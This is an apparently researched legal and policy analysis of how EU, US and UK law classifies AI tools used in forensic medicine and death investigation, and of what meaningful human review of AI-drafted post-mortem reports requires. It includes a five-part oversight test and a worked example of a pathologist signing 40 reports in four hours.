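A mortuary that buys an AI tool cannot assume that a regulator has checked it, or that any law requires its maker to design it for human oversight. Both depend on how the law classifies the tool, so the same software can face strict rules in a hospital and almost none in a mortuary. The classification usually depends on what the maker says the tool is for, whether its subject is living or dead, who uses it, and whether the output is used for a patient's care, an investigation or a court case.

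Legislators wrote most of this law with patients, police and judges in mind, so applying it to forensic medicine often means arguing by analogy. Here, "settled" describes an answer that follows from legislation in force or a court ruling, and a "reading" is an interpretation that a regulator or court could reject.

The European Union has two main laws on the subject. The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) controls which devices can be sold for medical use. The AI Act (2024/1689) reserves its heaviest duties, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. A system qualifies as high-risk either as a regulated product or through a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to these two routes, but it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret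 the Act authoritatively.

### What the maker says the tool is for

Both EU laws start from the intended purpose, the use the maker describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Two identical fracture detectors could therefore be in different legal categories if one maker sells to trauma units and the other to forensic institutes.

An LLM can have almost any purpose. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a general system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of the system's intended purpose. Ruling out police work in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's brochure shows a detective using the product.

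Buyers can also change a tool's classification. If a police force takes a general text tool that was not high-risk and sets it up to judge the credibility of witnesses, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act because it has changed the tool's purpose. A forensic institute that builds its own detector and uses it is a provider from the start.

A mortuary might also use a hospital's certified bleed detector on dead bodies. That use is outside the purpose the maker had it certified for, and the certificate is no evidence that it works on the dead.

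A maker cannot avoid high-risk status by promising that a pathologist will sign every report, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that status. Human involvement affects classification only as evidence that the tool's own task is minor, such as sorting documents before anyone assesses them.

### Whether software for the dead is a medical device

Article 2 of the Medical Device Regulation defines a medical device as an article, including software, that its manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a specific medical purpose. These purposes include diagnosing a disease or injury and investigating the anatomy or a physiological or pathological process.

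The definition does not require the human being to be alive. A post-mortem fracture detector is used to detect injuries and investigate anatomy, so it could qualify on the wording alone.

The argument against is stronger, because the purpose has to be medical. *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012) concerned a system for recording brain activity that its maker did not intend for medical use. The Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The case arose under an older directive, but the current Regulation includes the requirement in its definition of a medical device. Establishing how someone died so that a prosecutor can decide whether to bring charges looks like a legal purpose.

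The Regulation's other requirements are also hard to apply to the dead. A maker has to show that its device has a clinical benefit, which the Regulation defines by its effect on an individual's health, patient management or public health. Of these, only public health could plausibly apply to a dead body.

Software sold only for legal investigations of the dead is therefore probably not a medical device. Hospital autopsies are a harder case because the results may guide the care of living relatives, as when a family agrees to an autopsy partly to learn whether a heart condition is inherited. Software sold for that work would be more likely to count as having a medical purpose.

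The law is much clearer for living patients. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI systems used in clinics will often qualify as medical devices, depending on the manufacturer's intended purpose. An emergency department's bruise detector would qualify if its maker sells it for diagnosing injuries. If the maker sells it only for producing photographs for court, the medical purpose is again in doubt, even though the patient is alive.

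### The product route to high-risk status

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions that a system must meet. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

A diagnostic bruise detector meets both conditions. Under the Regulation's software rule, a program that informs diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an independent "notified body".

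If a post-mortem detector is not a medical device, it does not become high-risk as a product in its own right. The European Commission states that Article 6(1) does not extend product law to products that law did not already cover. If a maker builds the detector into a CT scanner that is itself a medical device, the detector must be a safety component to be high-risk under Article 6(1). A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people's health and safety, or property, if it failed. Missing a fracture in a dead body would not normally create that danger. It could contribute to a wrongful conviction, but this test concerns safety hazards.

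### Police, asylum and court uses

Annex III lists uses instead of products. The list is exhaustive, so a forensic tool does not become high-risk just because its errors could be serious. The uses closest to forensic medicine are in points 6, 7 and 8, which cover law enforcement, asylum and justice.

Point 6 applies to tools intended for law-enforcement authorities or for others working on their behalf. The European Commission says this covers police, prosecutors and prison services when they carry out law-enforcement tasks, as well as outsiders whom an authority asks for help in a specific case. Those outsiders would normally include a forensic institute examining a body for a prosecutor.

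The tool must also serve one of five listed uses. The most relevant is evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. According to the European Commission, this includes detecting a manipulated video or assessing a witness's credibility, but not enhancing an image, reconstructing a crime scene or matching the marks on a bullet against a database to identify a weapon.

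None of the Commission's examples for this use concerns an autopsy. By analogy with the bullet match, point 6 would not cover a fracture detector, because the detector produces a new finding and does not assess whether existing evidence is reliable. Point 6 would probably cover a tool that compares a bruise with a suspect's account of a fall, since the Commission includes checking whether evidence "aligns with other available information".

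This result is uncomfortable for a defendant because the high-risk rules would cover software that tested the evidence for consistency but not software that marked a scan, even though that mark may be the strongest evidence in the case.

The investigation must also be criminal. A tool intended only for deaths not suspected to be crimes would fall outside this use. If the tool is also sold for suspicious deaths, the maker must take those into account when classifying it, without waiting to see how each case develops.

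A new feature can bring a tool under another listed use. If the maker of a bruise detector adds a score for the patient's risk of further domestic violence and sells the tool to the police, it would be assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The Commission gives domestic violence risk assessment as an example of a high-risk use.

Point 7 covers tools that help public authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. Forensic doctors sometimes examine applicants for signs of torture, and some authorities use dental X-rays to estimate age. The European Commission counts early steps, such as analysing documents or interviews, as part of an examination if they are relevant to the decision. Point 7 would therefore probably cover software that judges whether a scar fits an applicant's story, if its maker intended it for the authority's doctors. It would probably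 also cover software that estimates age, where being a minor affects the outcome. Both conclusions are interpretations of the rule. A doctor hired by the applicant's lawyer is not working on the authority's behalf, so point 7 may not cover a tool made for that doctor.

Point 8 covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. In some European countries, a judge appoints the forensic expert. The European Commission says that such an expert may sometimes act on the court's behalf, if the court sets the task and keeps procedural control over it. An expert appointed by one of the parties does not act on the court's behalf.

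This may be the most likely way for an autopsy tool to become high-risk. A fracture detector sold to help court-appointed pathologists interpret a death could fall under point 8, while one sold only to defence experts would not. But this is one interpretation, and a maker could argue that point 8 doesn't cover the detector because it helps the pathologist, who then helps the judge.

A tool does not fall under point 8 merely because its output ends up in court. The European Commission's example is software that transcribes hearings. Errors in a transcript could affect someone's rights, but the software's purpose is only transcription. By the same reasoning, a hospital's bruise detector would stay outside point 8 even if a prosecutor later obtained its output.

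### The exception for preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a tool with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies, though the European Commission says that the provider must read these conditions narrowly. The exception does not cover tools that are high-risk through the product route.

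A preparatory task takes place before the assessment and has very little influence on its outcome, so indexing and searching a file would usually qualify. An AI-drafted opinion on the cause of death would not, because the Commission excludes tools that produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A provider cannot avoid this by splitting the tool into a harmless summariser and a separate drafting module, because the Commission assesses the combined system when its joint output influences a decision.

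An LLM that only summarises custody files is harder to classify. Its user may well be a law-enforcement authority, such as a prison service, but the European Commission does not regard arranging information or reconstructing a timeline as evaluating the reliability of evidence. In asylum cases, it accepts "neutral summaries" as preparatory, as long as the tool does not add facts, assess credibility or suggest an outcome. It is more cautious about court cases, and says software that summarises or selects the key arguments from a transcript may need a different classification from software that only transcribes.

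Whether a summariser qualifies for the exception depends largely on the word "neutral". The Commission does not treat a tool as merely procedural if it labels documents as useful or less useful. But every summary leaves something out, and the omission could matter as much as the ambulance crew's note did in the Montana prison death. Since classification depends on what the provider intends, a summariser could still qualify if it accidentally left out the fact that decides the case.

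The condition about completed human work could suit forensic practice better. The European Commission says this condition can cover tools that flag contradictions in finished work or link the work's conclusions to the evidence. A pathologist could record an independent first finding, complete the report and only then run the check. This would protect the first judgement from anchoring and might give the tool a lighter legal classification. However, a tool that proposed a different cause of death would not qualify, because it would be offering a new result instead of improving the old one.

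None of the four conditions exempts a tool that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life such as their health, reliability or behaviour. EU data protection law generally does not cover the dead, so analysing a body is probably not profiling. But a custody file also describes officers, nurses and other detainees. A summariser that rated an officer's conduct would probably be profiling that officer, and would then be high-risk if its use was on the list.

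### When the duties start and what may still change

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, or Regulation 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III.
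- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Section A of Annex I.

So neither set of duties applies yet in October 2026. Guides written before the change can give outdated deadlines. In June, for example, Dennstädt and colleagues told hospitals to be ready by August 2026. The Medical Device Regulation is already in force, so a hospital's bruise detector needs to comply with it now.

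Software already in use may have longer to comply. The European Commission says that systems on the market before a cut-off date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which is likely to matter for state forensic institutes and prisons. The Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus has since revised this grace period. An institute that wants to rely on it should read the amended Article 111(2).

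The guidelines may also change. The Commission published them as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. There is no formal timetable for adopting them, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and they will not be binding even when final.

A separate proposal could matter more for hospitals. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, the Commission says that only Article 6(1) and a few other provisions apply, and these do not include the human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. A bruise detector could therefore still be classified as high-risk, but most of the requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply to it.

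The Omnibus dates suggest, but do not prove, that devices are still in Section A. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, another law firm's summary, lists medical devices among the products with the August 2028 deadline. The same list includes vehicles, which belong to Section B, so being on it does not show that devices are in Section A. Whether the proposed move went ahead therefore remains uncertain until someone checks the current text of Annex I.

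### United States

The United States has no equivalent of Annex III, so the main federal question is whether the tool is a medical device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition of a device includes products intended for diagnosing "disease or other conditions" in people or animals. Neither this definition nor the EU's explicitly requires the person to be alive. A fracture detector sold for trauma patients is clearly a device, but the statute is unclear about one sold only to medical examiners.

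Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition in 2016. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image does not qualify, so the exclusion does not cover the fracture detector or, when used for diagnosis, the bruise detector.

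A tool outside the exclusion is a device only if it also meets the definition of one. A custody-file summariser with no diagnostic purpose does not meet that definition. It is less certain whether an LLM that drafts causes of death for lay coroners does. If it does, the exclusion would probably not apply, because a sheriff or funeral director who serves as coroner is not a health professional.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has addressed forensic use mainly for laboratory tests. In a 2024 rule, it said it would continue its general practice of not enforcing device requirements against tests intended solely for law enforcement. A federal court struck down the rule in 2025 on broader grounds. The FDA chose not to enforce the requirements, but it did not rule out that forensic products can be devices. Applying the same approach to software that analyzes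 scans of the dead is an interpretation of the FDA's position.

The FDA justified the practice partly by citing the protections of the judicial process, such as the rules of evidence and a defendant's right to a lawyer. That reasoning is weaker for death investigation, because many findings never reach a courtroom.

### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a device by purposes much like those in EU law, including the diagnosis of disease and injury in human beings. As in EU law, it is therefore unclear whether the definition covers tools used on the dead. A tool sold only for legal investigations of the dead is probably not a device, although a hospital tool for diagnosing living patients is.

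The Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards in England and Wales under a 2021 Act. Its remit covers scientific work done to investigate crime or prepare evidence for criminal proceedings, and its statutory code applies only to the activities it lists. An AI reading of a scan in a murder investigation might therefore fall under the code, but the same reading for a coroner in an apparently natural death generally would not.

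*Medico-legal considerations in post-mortem imaging data*, by Davendralingam, Shelmerdine and colleagues, describes this division between "forensic" and "coronial" imaging as largely procedural. Both serve a legal purpose and can produce evidence for a court. The paper also shows that little of the law on patient data applies after death. The statute on access to health records covers only records made during a person's life, and UK data protection law protects only the living.

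The Human Tissue Authority licenses some activities involving the dead. Its guidance classifies a plain post-mortem CT scan as non-invasive, while a scan with injected contrast needs a licence. The licence concerns what is done to the body, so a coroner could not use it to judge whether software can read the resulting images accurately.

Oversight of outside companies is especially weak. The Fuller Inquiry, set up after a hospital electrician sexually abused bodies in mortuaries, published its second report in 2025. Davendralingam and colleagues report that it identified serious gaps in the regulation of care after death, including a lack of regulation when outside post-mortem imaging services are used. The inquiry called the existing oversight "partial, ineffective and, in significant areas, completely lacking". A coroner therefore cannot assume that a regulator has already examined the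 company reading the scans. The inquiry was mainly concerned with the security and dignity of the dead, and its criticism does not show that AI tools are inaccurate.

Much therefore depends on the coroner's contract. Davendralingam and colleagues argue that the coroner controls the imaging data and that the company can use it only as the contract allows. The same contract could require the company to name any AI software it uses and to get permission before adding more. This matters more in areas that use more imaging. In 2024, 19 coroner areas used no post-mortem imaging, while Lancashire and Blackburn with Darwen carried out 88 percent of its post-mortems using only less invasive methods such as imaging.

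### Three tools side by side

The table assumes that each maker sells its tool only for the purpose given at the top of the column.

| | Post-mortem CT fracture detector, for legal investigations | Bruise detector, for diagnosis in an emergency department | LLM that summarises custody files for death reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device? | Probably not (reading) | Yes (settled) | No, as it has no medical purpose (settled) |
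| High-risk as a product under the AI Act? | No, if it is not a device or a safety component of one (settled) | Yes (settled) | No (settled) |
| High-risk under Annex III? | Probably not under point 6, but possibly under point 8 if sold for court-appointed experts (reading) | Probably not (reading) | Probably not if its summaries are neutral; possibly if it tests evidence for contradictions in a criminal case (reading) |
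| Start of any high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 (settled) | 2 August 2028 (settled), but most duties would fall away if devices moved to Section B | 2 December 2027 (settled) |
| US medical device? | Unclear (reading) | Yes, and image analysis rules out the exclusion (settled) | No (settled) |
| Medical device in Great Britain? | Probably not (reading) | Yes (settled) | No (settled) |
| Covered by the Forensic Science Regulator's code? | Only for criminal work that the code lists (settled) | Not when used for patient care (settled) | Only for criminal work that the code lists (settled) |

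The tool used on living patients has the clearest legal status. The two used in death investigations may not be covered by any AI-specific duties, although their errors can be harder to discover.

To check a classification, a reviewer should first compare the maker's stated intended purpose with how the office uses the tool. If the maker relies on a device certificate, the reviewer should check that the certificate covers that use. If the maker relies on the Article 6(3) exception, the reviewer should ask for its written assessment, including which of the four conditions it claims the tool meets. A tool outside the high-risk rules may still be unlawful to use.

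## What oversight duties require and when review is meaningful

A pathologist can read an AI-drafted report, agree with it and sign it without checking anything in it. Oversight law is meant to prevent this mostly indirectly, through rules on how providers build the software and whom an office puts in charge of it. Very little of it specifies how much checking the person signing must do.

The rules come from product regulation, clinical medicine and data protection. An office that is not bound by any of them can still use them as a benchmark, because what a person needs to catch a bad output does not depend on the software's legal status.

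### What the software must make possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the body that develops it or places it on the market, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For report-drafting software, the most foreseeable misuse is arguably signing drafts without reading them when many are waiting.

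The provider can build safeguards into the system, or specify measures for the deployer (the body that uses it) to put in place. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A pathologist using a bleed detector would need to know how it performs on decomposed bodies, and to notice if it began marking every head.
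- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. That describes nearly every forensic tool.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If "94 percent" appears beside a cause of death, the pathologist has to know whether it is the model's confidence in this case or its accuracy in some earlier test.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. A report template that will not close until someone accepts the AI's text would be hard to square with this.
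- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely. This matters most for systems that act by themselves. For a drafting tool, it may mean no more than halting the release of drafts into the case files.

An overseer could have all the abilities listed in Article 14 and still sign without reviewing the output, because the article does not require her to check anything. The list also omits how long she has for each case and whether she forms her own view before seeing the output. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on the article.

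### What the office must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A forensic institute could not meet this requirement by naming its IT manager, who may understand the software but cannot read a scan, or a trainee who reads scans well but has to release whatever the system drafts.

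"Support" is the vaguest of the four terms and may be the most useful to a pathologist. The article does not mention sufficient time or access to a colleague's opinion, but she could argue that support includes both. That is an interpretation, however, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. An institute might therefore assign a well-qualified pathologist, give her far too many cases, and claim to have complied.

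Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and, so far as it controls the input data, to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority. A pathologist who finds that a detector repeatedly misses skull fractures therefore needs to be able to report it to someone who has the power to switch it off.

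The duty to notify people fits death investigation poorly. Deployers of systems listed in Annex III must inform people that the system is used in decisions about them, but the dead cannot receive that notice, and the article does not mention their families.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, but training takes time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26 percent of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations under the Act. They argue that hospitals should start training staff now, because staff cannot interpret or override a system without understanding its limitations. Their advice is for hospitals, but the argument applies equally to forensic institutes.

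### Two people for a face match

The AI Act's most specific human check applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act does not require a second pathologist to confirm an AI-assisted homicide ruling.

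Recital 73 of the Act justifies the two-person rule by the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for the person identified. A mistaken homicide ruling can also have significant consequences, since it may start a murder investigation when nobody committed a crime. An alibi can sometimes disprove a face match, but a homicide ruling may be harder to disprove because a new autopsy is impossible if the body has been cremated.

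Face matches and death rulings also differ in ways that justify treating them differently. Two officers can compare a pair of photographs in minutes, while a proper second review of a death may take hours, in a profession already short of people. A face match can also lead straight to an arrest, whereas detectives, a prosecutor and perhaps a jury normally consider a homicide ruling before anyone is convicted, and a defence lawyer has a strong incentive to challenge it.

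Rulings of accident or natural death get no such scrutiny, because they often end the investigation. If software leads a pathologist to mistake a homicide for an accident, the error may never be discovered. An office that can do only a few second reviews might do better to use some of them on AI-assisted rulings that would close a suspicious case.

Forensic medicine already uses double review. German criminal procedure, for example, requires two doctors at a judicial autopsy. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) is useful because in a mortuary it would mean that the second reviewer sees the evidence before the AI draft.

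### The FDA's independent-review criterion

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI, while in the United States the possibility of human review can exclude clinical decision support software from device regulation. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must allow a health professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient. A maker can still sell software that fails this criterion, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

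The FDA (2026) explains its reading of the law in non-binding guidance dated 29 January. That document replaced one issued on 6 January, which had itself superseded the 2022 version, as the law firm Cooley records in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, the intended professional user and the patient population;
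- the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, with enough about the data for users to judge whether they represent their own patients;
- information specific to the patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted inputs.

A forensic tool could easily fail on validation, since few developers have tested their software on bodies from other places. Information about missing inputs could help a reviewer most. A note reading "Toxicology not yet received" beside a draft cause of death gives her something to act on, unlike a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The FDA also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the user.

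According to the FDA, automation bias increases when a decision is urgent because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore does not meet the criterion. Another law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA has still not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

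Autopsy reports are seldom clinically urgent, but a backlog can create the same shortage of time that concerns the FDA in urgent decisions. The FDA bases its test on the software's intended task, so a tool meant for unhurried review could pass and then be used in an office that allows a few minutes per case.

One of the FDA's examples is similar to drafting a forensic report. A program uses a radiologist's findings to propose a summary for a radiology or pathology report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a program. If the program also analyses the image to generate the findings, it remains a focus of FDA oversight.

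The example concerns patients, but the distinction is also useful in post-mortem work. A pathologist who compares a draft with findings she dictated will probably notice if a rib fracture is missing. If the software also produced the findings, she has to check them against the scan.

### WHO guidance and the UK Commission

The World Health Organization (WHO) and a recent British commission both want human oversight, but neither relies on it alone. The WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) puts human autonomy first among six principles, meaning that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It also proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system during development and use, with human supervision at set points. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images as well as text,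 warns that automation bias could lead professionals to overlook errors or hand difficult choices to a model. The guidance is not binding and concerns health care, including public health, more than legal investigations.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, had set it up a year earlier as an independent advisory body. According to the official announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. They broadly supported AI in healthcare, provided there were strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about its use.

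The Commission recommends monitoring AI devices throughout their working life and authorising new models in stages, with close supervision at first. It also wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to share responsibility. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (quoted by the trade publication HTN in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*).

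Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong. Its deputy medical director also criticised the Commission, in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, for making no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Unless that law is updated, the doctor might remain the easiest person to sue even if a contract describes the shared responsibility fairly.

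The recommendations do not change the law by themselves. The MHRA's announcement promised a formal government response, and the law firm Weightmans has since written, in *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), that the government backed the recommendations in full, but it would still have to legislate. The recommendations also concern healthcare, so they may not cover software that reads scans only for coroners. A coroner could still apply the idea about contracts by requiring a scan-reading company to state how many cases each reviewer handles in a session.

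### When a human signature counts in law

*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, warns that a person can be formally responsible for a decision that a system has in practice already made. Data protection law has had to distinguish human from automated decisions more precisely, because some of its safeguards apply only when no person actually makes the decision.

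Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company can't avoid this restriction simply by having an employee approve every output. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

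The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score predicting whether a person would repay debts and passed it to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

The Court reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning and can include calculating a score. The national court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would lose protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency that calculated it would not have to. The Court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out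 or end a contract with the person scored.

A scanning company that sends AI readings to a coroner is in a similar position to SCHUFA. If the coroner almost always adopts the reading, the company may in effect be making the decision, even though the coroner signs the certificate. This is an analogy, since the judgment concerned a credit score and a contract. The Court also did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

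High agreement with the software is ambiguous evidence of careless review, because a careful pathologist will also agree with accurate software most of the time. The findings she makes before seeing the software's output, or her responses to wrong outputs, would help distinguish her from someone who approves everything.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act relaxes restrictions on many automated decisions, but people subject to significant ones must still be able to learn about them, make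 representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Similar provisions apply to processing by law-enforcement authorities.

### Where data protection stops

These protections apply to living people. EU countries can set their own rules for dead people's data, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. A family in England cannot use the new UK provisions to challenge an automated decision about cause of death on behalf of the person who died.

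Some information in a death file concerns living people, such as the children of someone with a genetic heart condition or the officers named in a custody record. They may have rights over their own data, but they could use the rules on automated decisions only if a significant decision were made about them. An officer might argue that an AI-generated finding of death by restraint is such a decision. However, a prosecutor or employer would normally have to act on the finding first, and that step involves another person's judgement.

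When a doctor documents a living patient's injuries, data protection law covers that patient and gives health data extra protection. When the person is dead, "meaningful involvement" is mainly a standard borrowed from that law. A coroner's office can adopt it as policy, and an inquest or court can ask about it, but the next of kin may have no legal right to insist on it.

### A five-part test

The sources agree fairly closely on what a reviewer needs. Drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An exhausted reviewer may lack self-control, and one who mainly wants to clear a backlog may not have fitting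 intentions.

Forensic and medico-legal writers put more emphasis on working conditions. Niki Osborne, a human-factors researcher at New Zealand's public health and forensic science institute, writes in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that reviewers need the capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include specialists in legal medicine, gives a similar list for clinicians and adds independence.

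These accounts can be combined into five conditions:

| Condition | What to ask | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Could the reviewer have made this finding without the software, and does she know where the software tends to fail? | A lay official approves the reading of a scan |
| Access to the underlying evidence | Can she open the original images, results and statements while reviewing? | She receives only the draft or the marked slices |
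| Time | Can she examine the evidence the draft relies on and look for what it left out? | The schedule works only if she accepts nearly every draft |
| Independence | Did she form a view before seeing the output, and is she free from pressure by anyone with a stake in the result? | The draft opens before the evidence, or the reviewer answers to the police force under investigation |
| Power to reject | Can she change or discard the output without permission or penalty? | Rejecting a draft puts her behind on a quota |

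The test replaces "fitting intentions" with independence because an outside reviewer can check when a pathologist saw the draft and whom she reports to, but not what she intended. Time has its own row because Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not mention it. Self-control has no row, but it depends partly on time because most people check less carefully near the end of a long list.

An office has to meet all five conditions. Extra time does not help a coroner who cannot read a CT scan, and a skilled radiologist cannot find a missed fracture in slices she never receives. How fully an office must meet each condition can vary with the stakes. A program that puts documents in date order needs a lighter check than one that proposes a manner of death.

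Tambone and colleagues say that, to be competent, clinicians need only be able to assess a model's outputs against the clinical evidence, the facts of the case and their own judgement, without knowing how the model works internally. Osborne adds that a forensic expert must be able to describe how the tool influenced her thinking. That may be difficult because people are often poor judges of what influenced them, so a record of her view before and after using the tool would be more reliable than her memory.

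The test combines legal rules with expert argument, and nobody has shown that forensic offices that meet its conditions catch more errors. An office could meet all five and still miss errors, so it also needs to test its reviewers with known errors.

### Forty reports in four hours

Suppose a pathologist signs 40 AI-drafted reports in a four-hour session, an average of six minutes each. The National Association of Medical Examiners recommends that a pathologist perform no more than 250 autopsies a year, so if all 40 reports were for autopsies, she would have signed 16 percent of the recommended annual maximum in four hours.

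Whether this is meaningful oversight depends mostly on what she did before the session. If she performed the autopsies herself over the past two months and recorded her conclusions before the software drafted anything, she is mainly checking that each draft matches her notes, and her earlier findings give her independence from the draft. Six minutes might then be enough for a straightforward heart attack, but it would still be very short for a complicated death, such as one involving restraint and several drugs.

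The result is different if these are scan-only cases and the draft is her first contact with each death. A scan might contain 1,500 images. At five images per second, she would need five minutes to see each once, which leaves a minute for the toxicology, photographs, medical history and draft. Her review fails because she has too little time, however skilled she is, and because her judgment is not independent when she begins with the software's answer.

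A reviewer who spends four hours on 40 cases averages six minutes each, but she may be dividing her time sensibly. She might spend two minutes on each of 30 simple cases and 18 minutes on each of the ten difficult ones. Someone still has to decide which ten are difficult. If the software does this, its mistakes will affect both the drafts and how much checking they get. A fixed rule would be safer, for example that every death in custody and every child's death gets the longer review. The two-minute cases would still need someone to have examined the evidence beforehand.

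The schedule also affects her power to reject drafts. If she rejects two and spends 45 minutes writing each opinion from scratch, she has 150 minutes for the other 38 reports, or just under four minutes each. She is formally free to reject a draft, but each rejection leaves less time to check the others properly, so the schedule can discourage her from disagreeing even if no supervisor forbids it.

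Signing all 40 drafts unchanged does not prove that she failed to check them. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and its errors occur independently, there is about a 13 percent chance that a batch of 40 contains no errors. Over ten such sessions, though, the expected number of errors is 20, and the chance of none is practically zero. If she still had not changed a single draft, the office would have good reason to doubt the review. This calculation requires knowing the software's error rate on that office's cases.

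The office could give her longer, or let her record her conclusions before showing her the drafts. Both reduce the time saved. If a proper review took half an hour, 40 reports would take 20 hours, and the office would need to ask whether AI drafting was still worth its cost. It might be, since the software could improve the wording or catch an inconsistency. A supplier may well assume four hours of review in its demonstration, but the office would have to include all 20 in the business case.

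### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

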